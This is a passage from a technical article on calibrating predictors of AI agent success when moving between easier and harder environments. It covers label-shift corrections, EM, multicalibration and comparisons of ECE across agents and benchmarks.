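| Calibration on source labels, then EM | Unlabelled texts | 0.125 |
| Fitted intercept | Labelled texts | 0.031 |
| Platt scaling | Labelled texts | 0.029 |
| Isotonic regression | Labelled texts | 0.023 |

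The known-rate correction halved the error and improved 28 of the 30 transfers, while EM slightly increased the average error. Both methods add a constant to the log-odds, so EM must have estimated the constants badly. Poor calibration in the source collection can't be the main reason, since calibrating first didn't help. A small sample may have contributed in the ten transfers to one collection, which had only 115 texts for fitting corrections, but the other two collections had thousands.

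A more likely cause is that label shift didn't hold. The collections contain different kinds of text, and their annotators may not have used the emotion labels in the same way. The transferred classifiers also lost 55% of the discrimination that classifiers trained on the target achieved. A new agent environment may be more like this test than like a resampled set of photographs, because the tasks and tools change along with the success rate.

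A small number of labels was often enough. For film subtitles, about 50 randomly chosen labels worked nearly as well as the full set of more than 2,000. Rare emotions in the Reddit comments needed more labels, because small samples often contained no positive examples.

### Stated confidence and the implicit prior

EM needs a source base rate, and an agent's stated confidence doesn't come with one. Iqbal and colleagues tried a substitute called the implicit prior, the model's average prediction on unlabelled source examples. For an agent, the developer would average its stated confidence over past runs and use the result as s.

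EM relies on the fact that calibrated predictions average to the base rate, so their average can be used to estimate it. When nothing has shifted, EM leaves the predictions almost unchanged. It treats any change in the average as a change in the success rate.

Iqbal and colleagues tested this on Jev, the commercial model described earlier, by simulating moderate label shift on five text-classification datasets. EM with the implicit prior significantly lowered Jev's ECE on the two datasets where calibration was worst, by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech. It made no significant difference on the other three.

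Calibrating with labels before applying EM helped far more than EM alone. On hate speech, Jev's average ECE under shift was 0.271 without correction, 0.254 after EM, and 0.071 after bias-corrected temperature scaling followed by EM. The labels used for scaling came from the original data, not the shifted samples, so most of the gain came from correcting errors that Jev already made before the shift.

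The implicit prior can be far from the real class frequencies and still be useful. On financial sentiment, Jev gave the neutral class an average probability of 41%, although 59.5% of the examples were neutral. Iqbal and colleagues lowered the ECE from 0.107 to 0.089 by correcting with the implicit prior, but using the true frequencies instead raised it to 0.172. With the true frequencies, EM treats Jev's existing bias as a shift, as it does with the optimistic predictor above when s is 0.80.

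But Iqbal and colleagues point out that the implicit prior guarantees nothing, because predictions with a plausible average can still be badly calibrated. An agent that always states a 70% chance of success has an implicit prior of 0.70 but gives EM no information about which runs succeed.

EM with the implicit prior also can't remove overconfidence that was already present. GPT-5.2-Codex's predictions on SWE-bench Pro averaged 73%, but it succeeded on only 35% of the tasks. On more tasks like these, EM's estimate of the success rate would start at 73% and stay there.

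On harder tasks, EM may overcorrect. Suvarna and colleagues found that GLM-5.2's average prediction fell from 86% on the easier set of command-line tasks to 77% on the harder one. Suppose it had predicted either 96% or 76% for every task, with equal numbers of each on the easier set. If these predictions were calibrated at a base rate of 86%, the average prediction among failed runs would be 79%. The harder set's average of 77% is below that, so EM would estimate a success rate of zero, when the true rate was 62%. Stated confidence often varies little between tasks, which makes EM very sensitive to small changes in the average.

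### Using EM for agents

None of these label-shift studies tested agents, and none of the agent studies described earlier tested EM on a success predictor. This would be easy to test with existing data. A researcher could take predictors trained on one agent benchmark, hide the outcomes on another, run EM and compare its estimate with the true success rate. Repeating this over many pairs of benchmarks would show whether EM improves calibration more often than it harms it.

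Until someone does this, a developer should label at least a few target runs. Suppose they run EM on 100 unlabelled runs with the 80%/30% check and also label 25 other runs at random. If the true success rate is 20%, the standard error is about 10 points for the EM estimate and about 8 points for the estimate from the labelled runs. Combining the two reduces it to about 6 points if EM's assumptions hold.

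The developer can also use the labelled runs to test those assumptions. If the two estimates differ by more than about 25 points, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and the developer should use the labelled estimate. But with only 25 labels, this check would usually miss an error of 10 or 15 points in the EM estimate.

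## When harder environments change more than the success rate

The base-rate correction and EM both assume that a harder environment has more failures but that failures look the same as before. When this assumption is wrong, the corrected predictions can be too low or too high. If the predictor can already tell that the new tasks are hard, the correction lowers its predictions a second time. If failures in the new environment look more like successes, the correction doesn't lower the predictions enough.

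### When the predictor can see that tasks are hard

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and the predictor returns 0.9 for every easy task and 0.1 for every hard one. In the source environment, seven in eight tasks are easy, so the base rate is 7/8 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.1 = 0.80. In the target environment, only one in eight is easy, so the base rate is 0.20.

These are the same two base rates as in the earlier example, but here every prediction is still right. An easy task has a 90% chance of success in either environment, and only the mix of tasks has changed, which is called covariate shift.

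A developer who applies the base-rate correction anyway multiplies the odds by 0.0625, which turns predictions of 0.9 into 0.36 and predictions of 0.1 into 0.007. The ECE rises from 0 to 0.15, and the average prediction drops to 0.05 although 20% of runs succeed.

EM makes the error larger. Its first round averages the old predictions and gets the correct rate, 0.20. But the second round treats the drop from 0.80 to 0.20 as label shift and lowers every prediction, so the average falls to 0.05. The third round gives 0.015, and the estimate keeps falling towards zero.

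EM estimates a success rate of zero because the target has fewer easy tasks than label shift allows. Most source tasks were easy, so 44% of source failures happened on easy tasks. Under label shift, that share would be the same among target failures, so at least 44% of target tasks would be easy, even if every run failed. Only 12.5% are easy, and a success rate of zero gives the closest match.

Whether predictions need correcting depends on both the predictor and the environments. Suppose another predictor uses only the automatic check from earlier, which flags 80% of successes and 30% of failures on both easy and hard tasks. For this predictor, the same change in tasks is pure label shift, so its predictions need the full correction.

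### When the predictor sees difficulty imperfectly

Most predictors fall between these two. In the next table, the predictor receives only a guess at whether each task is easy or hard, and the guess is equally accurate for easy and hard tasks. The base rates are still 80% and 20%.

| Guesses that are right | Old prediction, task looks easy | Correct prediction in target | After base-rate correction | ECE, old | ECE, corrected |
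|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 95% | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |

In this example, the correction improves the predictions overall unless the guesses are right more than about 97% of the time. Even at 95% accuracy, the predictions need about half of the full shift in log-odds.

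The predictor has to be so accurate because the mix of tasks affects how often a task that looks hard really is hard. When guesses are 80% accurate, 64% of the source tasks that look hard are easy, because easy tasks are so common there. In the target environment, 97% of the tasks that look hard really are hard. A task that looks hard therefore justifies a much lower prediction in the target environment than in the source.

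Lipton and colleagues point out that neither label shift nor covariate shift holds when something unobserved affects both the evidence and the outcome. Here, the unobserved factor is the true difficulty of the task. They add that label shift can still be a good approximation, and in the 80% row it is.

### When failures look more like successes

Suppose the automatic check flags 50% of failures in the target environment instead of 30%, but still flags 80% of successes. Of 1,000 runs, 200 succeed and 800 fail, so the check flags 160 successes and 400 failures, or 56% of all runs.

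Using the old flag rates, the confusion-matrix method estimates a success rate of (0.56 − 0.30)/(0.80 − 0.30) = 0.52, and EM gives the same answer. Both estimates are above the true rate of 0.20 because the methods count the extra flagged failures as evidence of success.

| Predictions | Flagged run | Unflagged run | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.914 | 0.533 | 0.55 |
| Corrected with the estimate of 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
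| Corrected with the true rate of 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.067 | 0.07 |
| Fitted intercept | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Actual success rate | 0.286 | 0.091 | 0 |

After EM, a flagged run still has a prediction above 0.7, the threshold for accepting runs unchecked in the earlier example. The developer therefore accepts every flagged run, although 71% of them fail. The average cost is about $53 per run, compared with $30 for having a person check every run.

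Knowing the true success rate removes most of the error, but some remains because a flag is now weaker evidence of success. It was 2.67 times as common among successes as among failures, and now it is only 1.6 times as common. The AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.65. Adding a constant can't narrow the gap between the two predictions' log-odds, so even the fitted intercept leaves the predictions slightly wrong. Platt scaling with a slope of 0.62 can correct both predictions here.

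Failures can also become more obvious. If the check flagged only 10% of failures as successes in the target environment, it would flag 24% of all runs. The confusion-matrix estimate of the success rate would be −0.12, and EM would give zero. A developer who trusted the EM estimate would reject every run, although two thirds of the flagged runs succeed.

### Which case agent environments resemble

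The order of cause and effect is a rough guide to whether label shift or covariate shift is the better assumption. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls label shift a reasonable assumption when the label causes the evidence, as a disease causes symptoms. Lipton and colleagues link covariate shift to the opposite case, where the evidence causes the outcome. A task's description exists before the run and helps determine whether the run succeeds, so covariate shift is the closer fit for a predictor that relies on the description. Error messages and failed tests are more like symptoms, which makes them closer to label shift.

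Agent predictors often use information about both the agent's behaviour and the task. The early-stopping predictor from Shi and colleagues has 115 features describing the agent's behaviour and 320 summarizing text, of which 64 come from the task description. On SWE-bench Verified, it can also use the size of the reference patch and the benchmark's difficulty rating, so it has plenty of information about how hard a task is.

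But the predictor seems to rely mostly on behaviour. Removing the task description lowered its accuracy on stopped runs only from 95.0% to 94.5%, while removing the behavioural features reduced the share of runs it could stop from 35% to 23%. These results suggest that the predictor's case is closer to label shift, although other features may have made up for the missing description.

Confidence stated before a run depends much more on the task. The models that Suvarna and colleagues tested already lowered their confidence on harder tasks by most of the amount needed, so a full base-rate correction would count that adjustment twice.

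Label shift also requires failures to look alike in both environments, which is doubtful for agents. An agent that fails an easy task may get visibly stuck, retrying the same edit and getting the same error. On a harder task, it may write a patch that runs and passes its own tests but fails the benchmark's hidden tests. A predictor that relies on visible signs of trouble would miss these failures.

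Reasoning benchmarks provide some evidence of this. *Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) ran models 16 times on each question and chose the answer by a vote that gave better-scored attempts more weight. The system answered only if the winning share was above a threshold. In one setup, 37% of the wrong answers it gave came mostly from attempts that had run out of space and happened to end on the same number. Agents that hit a step limit on hard tasks could fail in a similar way.

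A change in the scoring rule can have the same effect. On 35 of 1,300 competition problems, all 16 of one model's attempts gave the same answer and the grader rejected it. At least 24 of those answers were correct but written in a different form, such as −1/4 instead of −0.25. An environment with a stricter grader will count more correct answers as failures, and these failures will look exactly like successes.

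Gu and colleagues also measured how much of the error after a move comes from difficulty alone. They set the threshold on one of two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (school level) or MATH (competition level), and used it on the other. The rate of confident errors is the share of questions where the vote is wrong, multiplied by the share of those wrong votes that pass the threshold. Label shift changes only the first share.

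For R1-Qwen-1.5B, the vote was right on 87% of GSM8K questions and 62% of MATH questions, so difficulty alone would triple the rate of confident errors. For Gemma-4-E4B, accuracy fell from 91% to 59%, which would more than quadruple the rate. Both models made several times as many confident errors on MATH as the threshold was meant to allow, and difficulty contributed more to this than the change in how the scores behaved. In several moves from hard to easy questions, however, the change in the scores mattered more. The success rate therefore explains much of the error, but correcting for it alone would often leave a substantial part. Resetting the threshold on 25 labelled questions brought errors under control in every case, although the system then answered fewer questions.

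Different tools and scaffolds can change the evidence even when the tasks stay the same. Shi and colleagues tested 37 agents on Terminal-Bench with two sets of training data. One left out every run with the tested agent's model, and the other every run with its scaffold. At a threshold of 0.85, 82% of the runs stopped as successes really succeeded when the model was new, but only 69% when the scaffold was new. The tested agents and tasks were the same both times, so their success rates can't explain the difference, although the success rates in the two training sets may have differed. Shi and colleagues argue that a scaffold determines the rhythm of actions and feedback, so a new one disturbs the behavioural features.

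Moving to a new agent environment is therefore likely to bring all of these changes at once. Label shift is most plausible when the scaffold, tools and grader stay the same and the predictor relies on signs of trouble during the run. It is least plausible when the predictor relies on the task description or the agent uses an unfamiliar scaffold.

### How to check the assumption

Correcting under the wrong assumption can be worse than not correcting at all. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) compared 13 ways of estimating how common a class is. On ten datasets with simulated label shift, EM, the confusion-matrix method and a related method had average ranks between 4.1 and 4.9, while simply counting the classifier's positive predictions had an average rank of 9.0.

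The results reversed when Moreo moved sentiment classifiers between film and business reviews, as a test of covariate shift. Half the reviews in each collection were positive, so the true rate hardly changed. Here, simple counting usually beat the methods designed for label shift. The best method in this test, TransCal, came last in the label-shift test. It recalibrates a classifier by giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target inputs. (Moving between kinds of review probably changes more than the mix of inputs, so this was only an approximate test of covariate shift.)

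The table shows what a developer would see in three of the examples above. The success rate falls from 80% to 20% in all three.

| Measurement in the target environment | Label shift | Visible difficulty | Failures look better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average old prediction | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Average after correction with the true rate | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Confusion-matrix estimate | 0.20 | −0.57 | 0.52 |
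| EM estimate | 0.20 | 0 | 0.52 |
| AUROC (source value in brackets) | 0.75 (0.75) | 0.77 (0.77) | 0.65 (0.75) |

If the developer has labelled enough runs to estimate the success rate, the easiest check is to compare that rate with the average prediction before and after correction. If the uncorrected average already matches, there is no reason to shift the predictions. If only the corrected average matches, label shift is plausible. If neither matches, the developer should fit an intercept to the labelled runs instead of using the formula.

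An estimated success rate below 0 or above 1 is another warning sign, and checking for it requires no target labels. EM can't produce such an estimate because it keeps the rate between 0 and 1, so the developer also needs to calculate the confusion-matrix estimate. For the predictor moved from MMLU-Pro to HLE, the version of that formula based on average predictions gives about −2 when using the success rates inferred earlier, which is strong evidence against pure label shift.

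Chance can also push an estimate slightly out of range, especially, as Lipton and colleagues note, when a class is rare in the target environment. So the developer should compare the result with its sampling error. In the example with visible difficulty, 100 runs would include about 12 easy tasks, but label shift predicts at least 44. The shortfall is more than six standard errors, so chance can't explain it.

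An estimate inside the range is only weak evidence that label shift holds. If the check flags 56% of runs, label shift with a success rate of 0.52 fits that figure exactly, even when the true rate is 0.20, and the error can't be detected from the unlabelled flags.

More detailed evidence gives the developer a better chance of noticing that something besides the success rate has changed. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the labelled source examples to match the estimated target rate, then testing whether their features still differ from those of the target examples. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) applies the same idea to medical images. If differences remain after adjusting for how common the disease is, something else has changed too.

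With target labels, the developer can test the label shift assumption by comparing source and target scores separately for successes and failures. Moreo explains that under label shift, the score distribution within each group stays the same. In the example with visible difficulty, easy tasks make up 98% of successes in the source environment but 56% in the target. Among failures, their share falls from 44% to 2%. The AUROC is still 0.77 in both environments, so a stable AUROC isn't enough to establish label shift.

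This comparison requires more labels than estimating the success rate. Suppose the developer has 40 labelled failures from the source environment and labels 25 target runs, of which about 20 fail. A rise in the flag rate among failures from 30% to 50% would be only 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 100 labelled target runs, the same rise would be 2.2 standard errors. The comparison among successes is even less precise because there are fewer of them. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) provides formal tests for changes in P(x|y) and P(y|x), with statistics for comparing the sizes of those changes.

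### An audit of success predictors for coding agents

Cao ran the most direct test of the correction on agent runs, using early-stopping predictors like those Shi and colleagues designed. Shi and colleagues train their success and failure classifiers on partial runs, one ending at each step of the full run. They weight the partial runs so that each full run counts equally, whatever its length, so the base rate is still measured per run. They fit the Platt scaling on separate runs.

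Cao used 4,989 runs by ten models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and removed the features based on reference solutions. For each model, Cao trained the predictors on the other nine models' runs, set both thresholds to 0.95, and applied the predictors to that model's runs. The system stopped 2,465 runs as successes and 357 as failures, and let 2,167 finish.

Cao then corrected the probabilities using the true success rates of the training models and the held-out model. For the failure predictor, this meant subtracting ln r from the log-odds instead of adding it. The correction changed the confidence attached to each stop, but not when runs stopped. The gap in the table is the average confidence minus the share of stops that were right.

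| Predictor and model | Early stops | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, all models | 2,465 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| Failure, all models | 357 | 0.106 | 0.042 |
| Success, GPT-5 mini | 235 | 0.186 | 0.142 |
| Failure, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61 | 0.115 | 0.111 |
| Failure, Claude Opus 4.6 | 41 | 0.111 | 0.105 |

Nearly all of the correction's large apparent benefit to the failure predictor comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro. Its recorded success rate was 100%, so the system was wrong all 25 times it stopped one of the model's runs as a failure. Those 25 stops account for about 63% of the original gap of 0.106. For the other nine models, the gap was about 0.042 before the correction and no smaller afterwards.

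The correction isn't properly defined for Gemini 3 Pro either. Its 100% success rate makes r infinite, so every corrected probability of failure is exactly zero. Cao therefore excluded this model when counting the large gaps that remained. The 100% may also be a data error, since it exceeds the 95% that Anthropic reported for the much newer Claude Fable 5.

The base-rate correction helped with GPT-5 mini but was too small. The success predictor's average confidence was 0.97, but only 78% of the runs it stopped had succeeded. The correction lowered the average to 0.93, a shift of about 0.9 in log-odds, but it needed a shift of about 2.2 to match the actual success rate. Something besides the success rate must have made GPT-5 mini's failures look like successes, or the predictor was already overconfident at the moment of stopping.

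The success rate still seems to matter. The success predictor made more mistakes on models that succeeded less often, with a rank correlation of −0.79 between its error and the success rate (−0.71 without Gemini 3 Pro). With ten models, this correlation is suggestive at most, and weaker models may also fail in less obvious ways.

To rule out differences between the trained predictors, Cao also left out two models at a time and applied the same predictor to both. The typical difference between two models' corrected gaps was only 1.8 percentage points for the success predictor and 3.9 for the failure predictor. But GPT-5 mini's success gap appeared in all nine of its usable pairings (median 0.138), and Claude Opus 4.6's failure gap appeared in all eight of its usable pairings (median 0.111). These errors therefore seem specific to certain models, and a pooled average would hide them.

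Raising the threshold as a precaution would have made GPT-5 mini's predictions overstate success by more. Its corrected gap was 0.113 at a threshold of 0.90 and 0.170 at 0.975.

All ten models in the audit attempted the same 500 tasks, so the audit can't show what happens when the tasks get harder. It also uses the true success rate, which a developer would have to estimate.

Cao repeated the analysis on Terminal-Bench with 29 models in one scaffold, training new predictors on that benchmark. The results were inconclusive for the two persistent errors. The system stopped none of GPT-5 mini's runs as successes, leaving no gap to measure. It stopped 45 of Claude Opus 4.6's runs as failures, with a corrected gap of 6.2 percentage points and a 95% interval from −10.9 to 25.6. Across the 27 models with enough stops, the failure predictor's typical corrected gap was only about one percentage point.

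### How early stopping can create a gap by itself

Some of the error in an audit like this may occur even if the predictor stays in its original environment. Platt scaling calibrates the scores over all the steps of all the runs, but the system uses only the first score in each run that crosses the threshold. Those scores can be less reliable than the same scores are on average across all steps.

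Suppose 96 runs of equal length reach a score of 0.95. Of these, 76 stay at 0.95 for ten steps each and succeed. The other 20 stay there for only two steps each, then get lower scores and fail. Successful runs supply 760 of the 800 steps scored 0.95, so the score is perfectly calibrated over steps. But the system stops each run at its first step scored 0.95, and only 76 of the 96 runs, or 79%, would have succeeded. The score is therefore 0.16 too high for the stopped runs, even though the agent, environment and success rate haven't changed.

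This wouldn't happen if each score were the true probability of success given everything in the run so far. A run that had just reached 0.95 would then have a 95% chance of success, whatever rule the developer used to choose the step. Calibration over all steps is a weaker property, because overconfidence at early crossings can cancel out underconfidence at later steps.

The base-rate correction can't remove this gap, because r is 1 when the success rate hasn't changed. The developer can check for it by applying the stopping rule to held-out runs from the source environment and comparing the confidence at each stop with the outcome. If they find one, they can refit the calibration using only the score at each run's stopping step, and then measure what changes in the new environment.

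## Reporting calibration separately for easy and hard environments

An evaluator who tests a success predictor in several environments can report calibration figures for all runs combined or for each environment separately. Combined figures can look excellent even if the predictor is badly wrong in every environment, because predictions that are too high in the hard environments cancel predictions that are too low in the easy ones. Separate figures show these errors, but each is based on fewer runs and is therefore noisier.

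### The argument for separate figures

The argument has four premises:

1. The developer usually knows which environment a run comes from.
2. A threshold calculated from costs leads to good decisions only if the probabilities are accurate in that environment.
3. A predictor can be calibrated over a mixture of environments without being calibrated in any of them.
4. Success rates vary so widely between environments that large errors in opposite directions are likely.

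Errors in easy and hard environments can cancel when their runs are combined. Suppose an evaluator tests 200 runs from an environment where 80% succeed and 200 from one where 20% succeed, and the predictor returns 0.5 for every run. Half of all the runs succeed, so the combined ECE is 0. But the prediction is 0.3 too low in the easy environment and 0.3 too high in the hard one.

The combined ECE also depends on the mix of runs, even when the predictor stays the same. If four fifths of the test runs came from the hard environment, 32% of all test runs would succeed and the combined ECE would be 0.18.

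The argument is weaker when the developer can't tell the environments apart. If easy and hard tasks arrive in one unlabelled queue, 0.5 is a fair prediction for each run and the combined ECE measures the right thing, but only as long as the proportions of easy and hard tasks match those in the test.

Large errors do cancel in real data. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) examines predictions of whether Qwen3-8B's answers were correct. Among answers about computer security with a predicted chance of 70 to 80%, the average prediction was 76.1% and 74.7% were correct, which looks almost perfect. The average prediction was about 76% whether or not the model had considered several plausible answers in its written reasoning, but only 50.0% of answers were correct when it had, compared with 90.6% when it hadn't. Similarly,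 single models had gaps of 11 to 14 percentage points that did not show in Cao's combined figures for coding agents.

The same thing can happen within one environment as a run gets longer. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, gave a Qwen2.5-32B agent 300 HotpotQA questions and up to six steps to answer each one. At every step, the agent stated the chance that its final answer would be correct. The gap in the table is average confidence minus the success rate, in percentage points, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

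| Step | Average confidence | Success rate | Gap | Gap after recalibration | Runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 66% | −17 | −7 | 300 |
| 2 | 63% | 66% | −3 | −3 | 299 |
| 3 | 84% | 68% | +16 | +1 | 256 |
| 4 | 62% | 35% | +28 | +26 | 55 |
| 5 | 56% | 28% | +28 | +32 | 29 |
| 6 | 45% | 13% | +32 | +41 | 15 |

Most questions took three steps, and the agent usually failed those that took longer. The success rate falls from 66% to 13% as the steps progress, which makes later steps resemble harder environments. The combined ECE of 0.125 averages over errors in both directions.

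Lin and colleagues then fitted one isotonic regression to all steps together. The combined ECE fell to 0.028, but the gaps at steps 4 to 6 hardly improved, and two of them grew. About 90% of the predictions came from the first three steps, so those steps dominated the fit. At step 1, the agent's low predictions were too low, so the fit raised low predictions at every step, including step 6, where they were already too high.

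The pattern also appeared in much longer runs. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, a Qwen3.5-9B agent was 12 points underconfident over the first ten steps and 42 points overconfident over the last ten of 50. A Llama-3.1-8B agent was overconfident throughout, by 30 points early on and 83 points at the end.

### Calibrating within every group

Multicalibration formalizes this requirement. A predictor is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every group on a chosen list, and the groups may overlap. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) credits the idea to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues in 2018. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) argues that language models need it because their accuracy varies so much between tasks. A score that is perfectly calibrated overall could still be too high for academic citations and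 too low for the capitals of US states.

The definition allows some error within each group. Fedorova and colleagues measure this error as the squared gap between each prediction and the success rate among the group's runs that receive that prediction, averaged over all the group's runs. They require it to be at most α/μ, where α is a tolerance and μ is the group's share of all runs, so smaller groups can have larger errors. With α = 0.001, a constant gap of up to 0.045 is acceptable in an environment that supplies half the runs, but up to 0.14 in one that supplies 5%. A developer who cares about a rare, hard environment should check its error directly.

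A simple algorithm can make a predictor multicalibrated:

1. For each combination of a group and a predicted value, multiply the squared gap by the combination's share of all runs.
2. Find the combination with the largest result and replace its prediction with the success rate observed there.
3. Repeat until every group is within the tolerance.

If the success rates are exact, each replacement lowers the Brier score by the number calculated in step 1. For the constant prediction of 0.5, that number is 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045 in each environment. The two replacements together lower the score from 0.25 to 0.16, and the predictor now returns 0.8 for every easy run and 0.2 for every hard one.

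The choice of groups affects how much this helps. Fedorova and colleagues first grouped questions by topic, then added groups based on the model's reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or checked a step. Adding the reasoning groups lowered the Brier score by a further 4.5 to 15.0% across four question-answering benchmarks. Using the reasoning groups alone also improved calibration across topics, even though the fit used no topic information. Groups based on an agent's behaviour might similarly correct some of the errors between environments, but this experiment used single answers rather than agent runs.

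### Why AUROC needs separate figures too

The predictor that returns 0.8 for every run in the easy environment and 0.2 for every run in the hard one is perfectly calibrated in each. Its AUROC within each environment is only 0.50, because all runs there get the same prediction and every pair is a tie. Its AUROC on the combined runs is still 0.80. A random success comes from the easy environment 80% of the time, and a random failure comes from the hard one 80% of the time. The success therefore has the higher prediction in 64% of pairs and the same prediction in 32%, and counting ties as half gives 0.80.

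*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) gives a real example in which much of the improvement came from learning the base rate. Hathidara trained a Qwen2.5-7B agent on ALFWorld with reinforcement learning. At every step the agent stated a confidence c that the run would succeed, and after the run it received a reward based on 1 − (c − y)². Hathidara tested four variants of this reward.

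Training cut the ECE from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the Brier score from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. These figures count every step separately. About 20% of the untrained agent's runs succeeded, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful runs, so failed runs must have been about four times as long as successful ones. The untrained agent's average confidence was 0.475, which is 0.418 above the 5.7% rate and almost exactly equal to its ECE. Nearly all of the error therefore came from average confidence being too high.

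After training, average confidence fell to between 0.082 and 0.163, and Hathidara attributes much of the improvement to the agent learning the base rate. The Brier scores support this explanation. Across the versions tested, 4.6 to 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, so always predicting the base rate would give a Brier score of 0.044 to 0.054, the same range as the trained agents' scores.

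The first three steps contain more evidence of real discrimination. There, a constant would score about 0.15 to 0.16, and the trained agents scored 0.137 to 0.157. To find out what the agents had learned, Hathidara calculated AUROC in four ways:

- Pooled AUROC compares any step from a successful run with any step from a failed run.
- Between-task AUROC first replaces each confidence with the average for its task, so only differences between tasks count.
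- Within-task AUROC compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, then averages over the tasks that have both.
- Depth-matched AUROC compares attempts at the same task and the same step number.

| AUROC | Steps included | Untrained | Trained (four variants) | Variants with a clear gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | First three | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 | 4 |
| Between-task | First three | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 | 1 |
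| Within-task | First three | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 | 0 |
| Depth-matched | All | 0.633 | 0.607–0.685 | 0 |

The trained agents became better at recognizing early which tasks they would fail, but there is no clear sign that they became better at distinguishing successful from failed attempts of the same task. Only 15 to 20 of the 128 test tasks had both successful and failed attempts, so a moderate improvement could have gone unnoticed.

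Hathidara matched the step numbers because failed runs are longer. Giving later steps lower scores produced a pooled AUROC of 0.817 over all steps of the untrained agent's runs, compared with 0.740 for the agent's stated confidence. This rule also beat the trained agents, but it was no better than chance over the first three steps.

On TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the within-task AUROC over the first three steps did rise, by 0.07. Hathidara could not tell whether the rise came from the calibration reward or from the agent stating its confidence in the correct format more often.

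Training of this kind also fits an agent's stated confidence to a particular environment, which is not normally the case. An agent that has learned to state 10% confidence on ALFWorld may be far too pessimistic in an easier environment.

### Comparing agents with different success rates

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw a different lesson from the effect of base rates. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, they argue that comparing the ECE of two models with different accuracy is unfair, and propose adjusting for the difference.

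Their proof assumes that two models have the same distribution of confidence in their right answers and the same distribution in their wrong ones. Only the share of right answers differs. This is label shift, with models in place of environments. If confidence is at least as high as accuracy in every bin, then

ECE = μ₀ − a(1 − μ₁ + μ₀),

where a is accuracy, μ₁ is average confidence in right answers and μ₀ is average confidence in wrong answers. The ECE falls steadily as accuracy rises.

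For the automatic check in the earlier example, the old predictions of 0.914 and 0.533 give a μ₁ of 0.838 and a μ₀ of 0.648. The formula then gives an ECE of 0 at a success rate of 80% and 0.49 at 20%, as before. Above 80%, the predictions are too low, so the condition fails and the ECE rises again, reaching 0.12 at a success rate of 95%.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect on five question-answering datasets with eight pairs of models, some differing in size and others in how much reasoning they did. Differences in accuracy and differences in ECE correlated at −0.67 (95% interval −0.81 to −0.45). More accurate models therefore usually had lower ECE, though the correlation alone doesn't show how much of that is due to accuracy.

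To adjust for accuracy, Yang and colleagues reweight the answers of the more accurate model. If its accuracy is a_A and the other model's is a_B, each of its right answers gets the weight a_B/a_A and each wrong answer gets (1 − a_B)/(1 − a_A), which makes its weighted accuracy a_B. They also tried two other adjustments. One keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, and the other has both models judge the same answers.

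On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 41% correctly and Qwen2.5-72B answered 72% correctly. The expected calibration error (ECE) of their stated confidence was 0.328 for the small model and 0.206 for the large one. After reweighting, the large model's ECE rose to 0.400, so the small model appeared better calibrated.

Such reversals occurred in 265 of 720 comparisons, or 37%. Many were uncertain, since only 122 of the 265 appeared in at least 95% of the samples when Yang and colleagues resampled the questions. Reversals were much less common when the two models' accuracy differed by less than ten points.

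But a reversal doesn't show that the original ECE was wrong. Suppose agent A succeeds on 80% of its runs and agent B on 20%, and each has a predictor that is perfectly calibrated for that agent. Both predictors use the automatic check, which has the same flag rates for both agents.

| Agent | Success rate | Predictions | ECE | ECE, reweighted to 20% | ECE, reweighted to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
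| A | 80% | 0.914 and 0.533 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| B | 20% | 0.40 and 0.067 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Reweighting makes a perfectly calibrated predictor look badly miscalibrated, because it changes the success rate without changing the predictions. The comparison also depends on the target success rate, with B's predictor looking better at 20% and A's at 80%. Yang and colleagues always adjust the more accurate model to match the accuracy of the weaker one, so B's predictor would look better in a case like this.

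Their method estimates how well these confidence scores would perform if the model were right less often but still assigned confidence to right and wrong answers as it does now. This helps a researcher who wants to separate a model's confidence from its accuracy. A developer who wants to know whether agent A succeeds 70% of the time when its predicted chance of success is 70% should use the ordinary ECE.

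Reweighting can also serve as a stress test. Before moving a predictor to a new environment, the developer can reweight labelled source runs to match the success rate they expect there. The ECE on the reweighted runs is the ECE that label shift alone would produce.

### Small groups and badly chosen groups

Splitting the runs between environments makes ECE less reliable. ECE averages the absolute gaps between predicted and observed success rates, so random errors in different bins add up instead of cancelling. If a perfectly calibrated predictor's predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1 over ten bins, its ECE will average about 0.03 with 1,000 runs and 0.10 with 100. Dividing 1,000 runs equally between ten environments would therefore make its apparent calibration error about three times as large in each environment as in the pooled runs.

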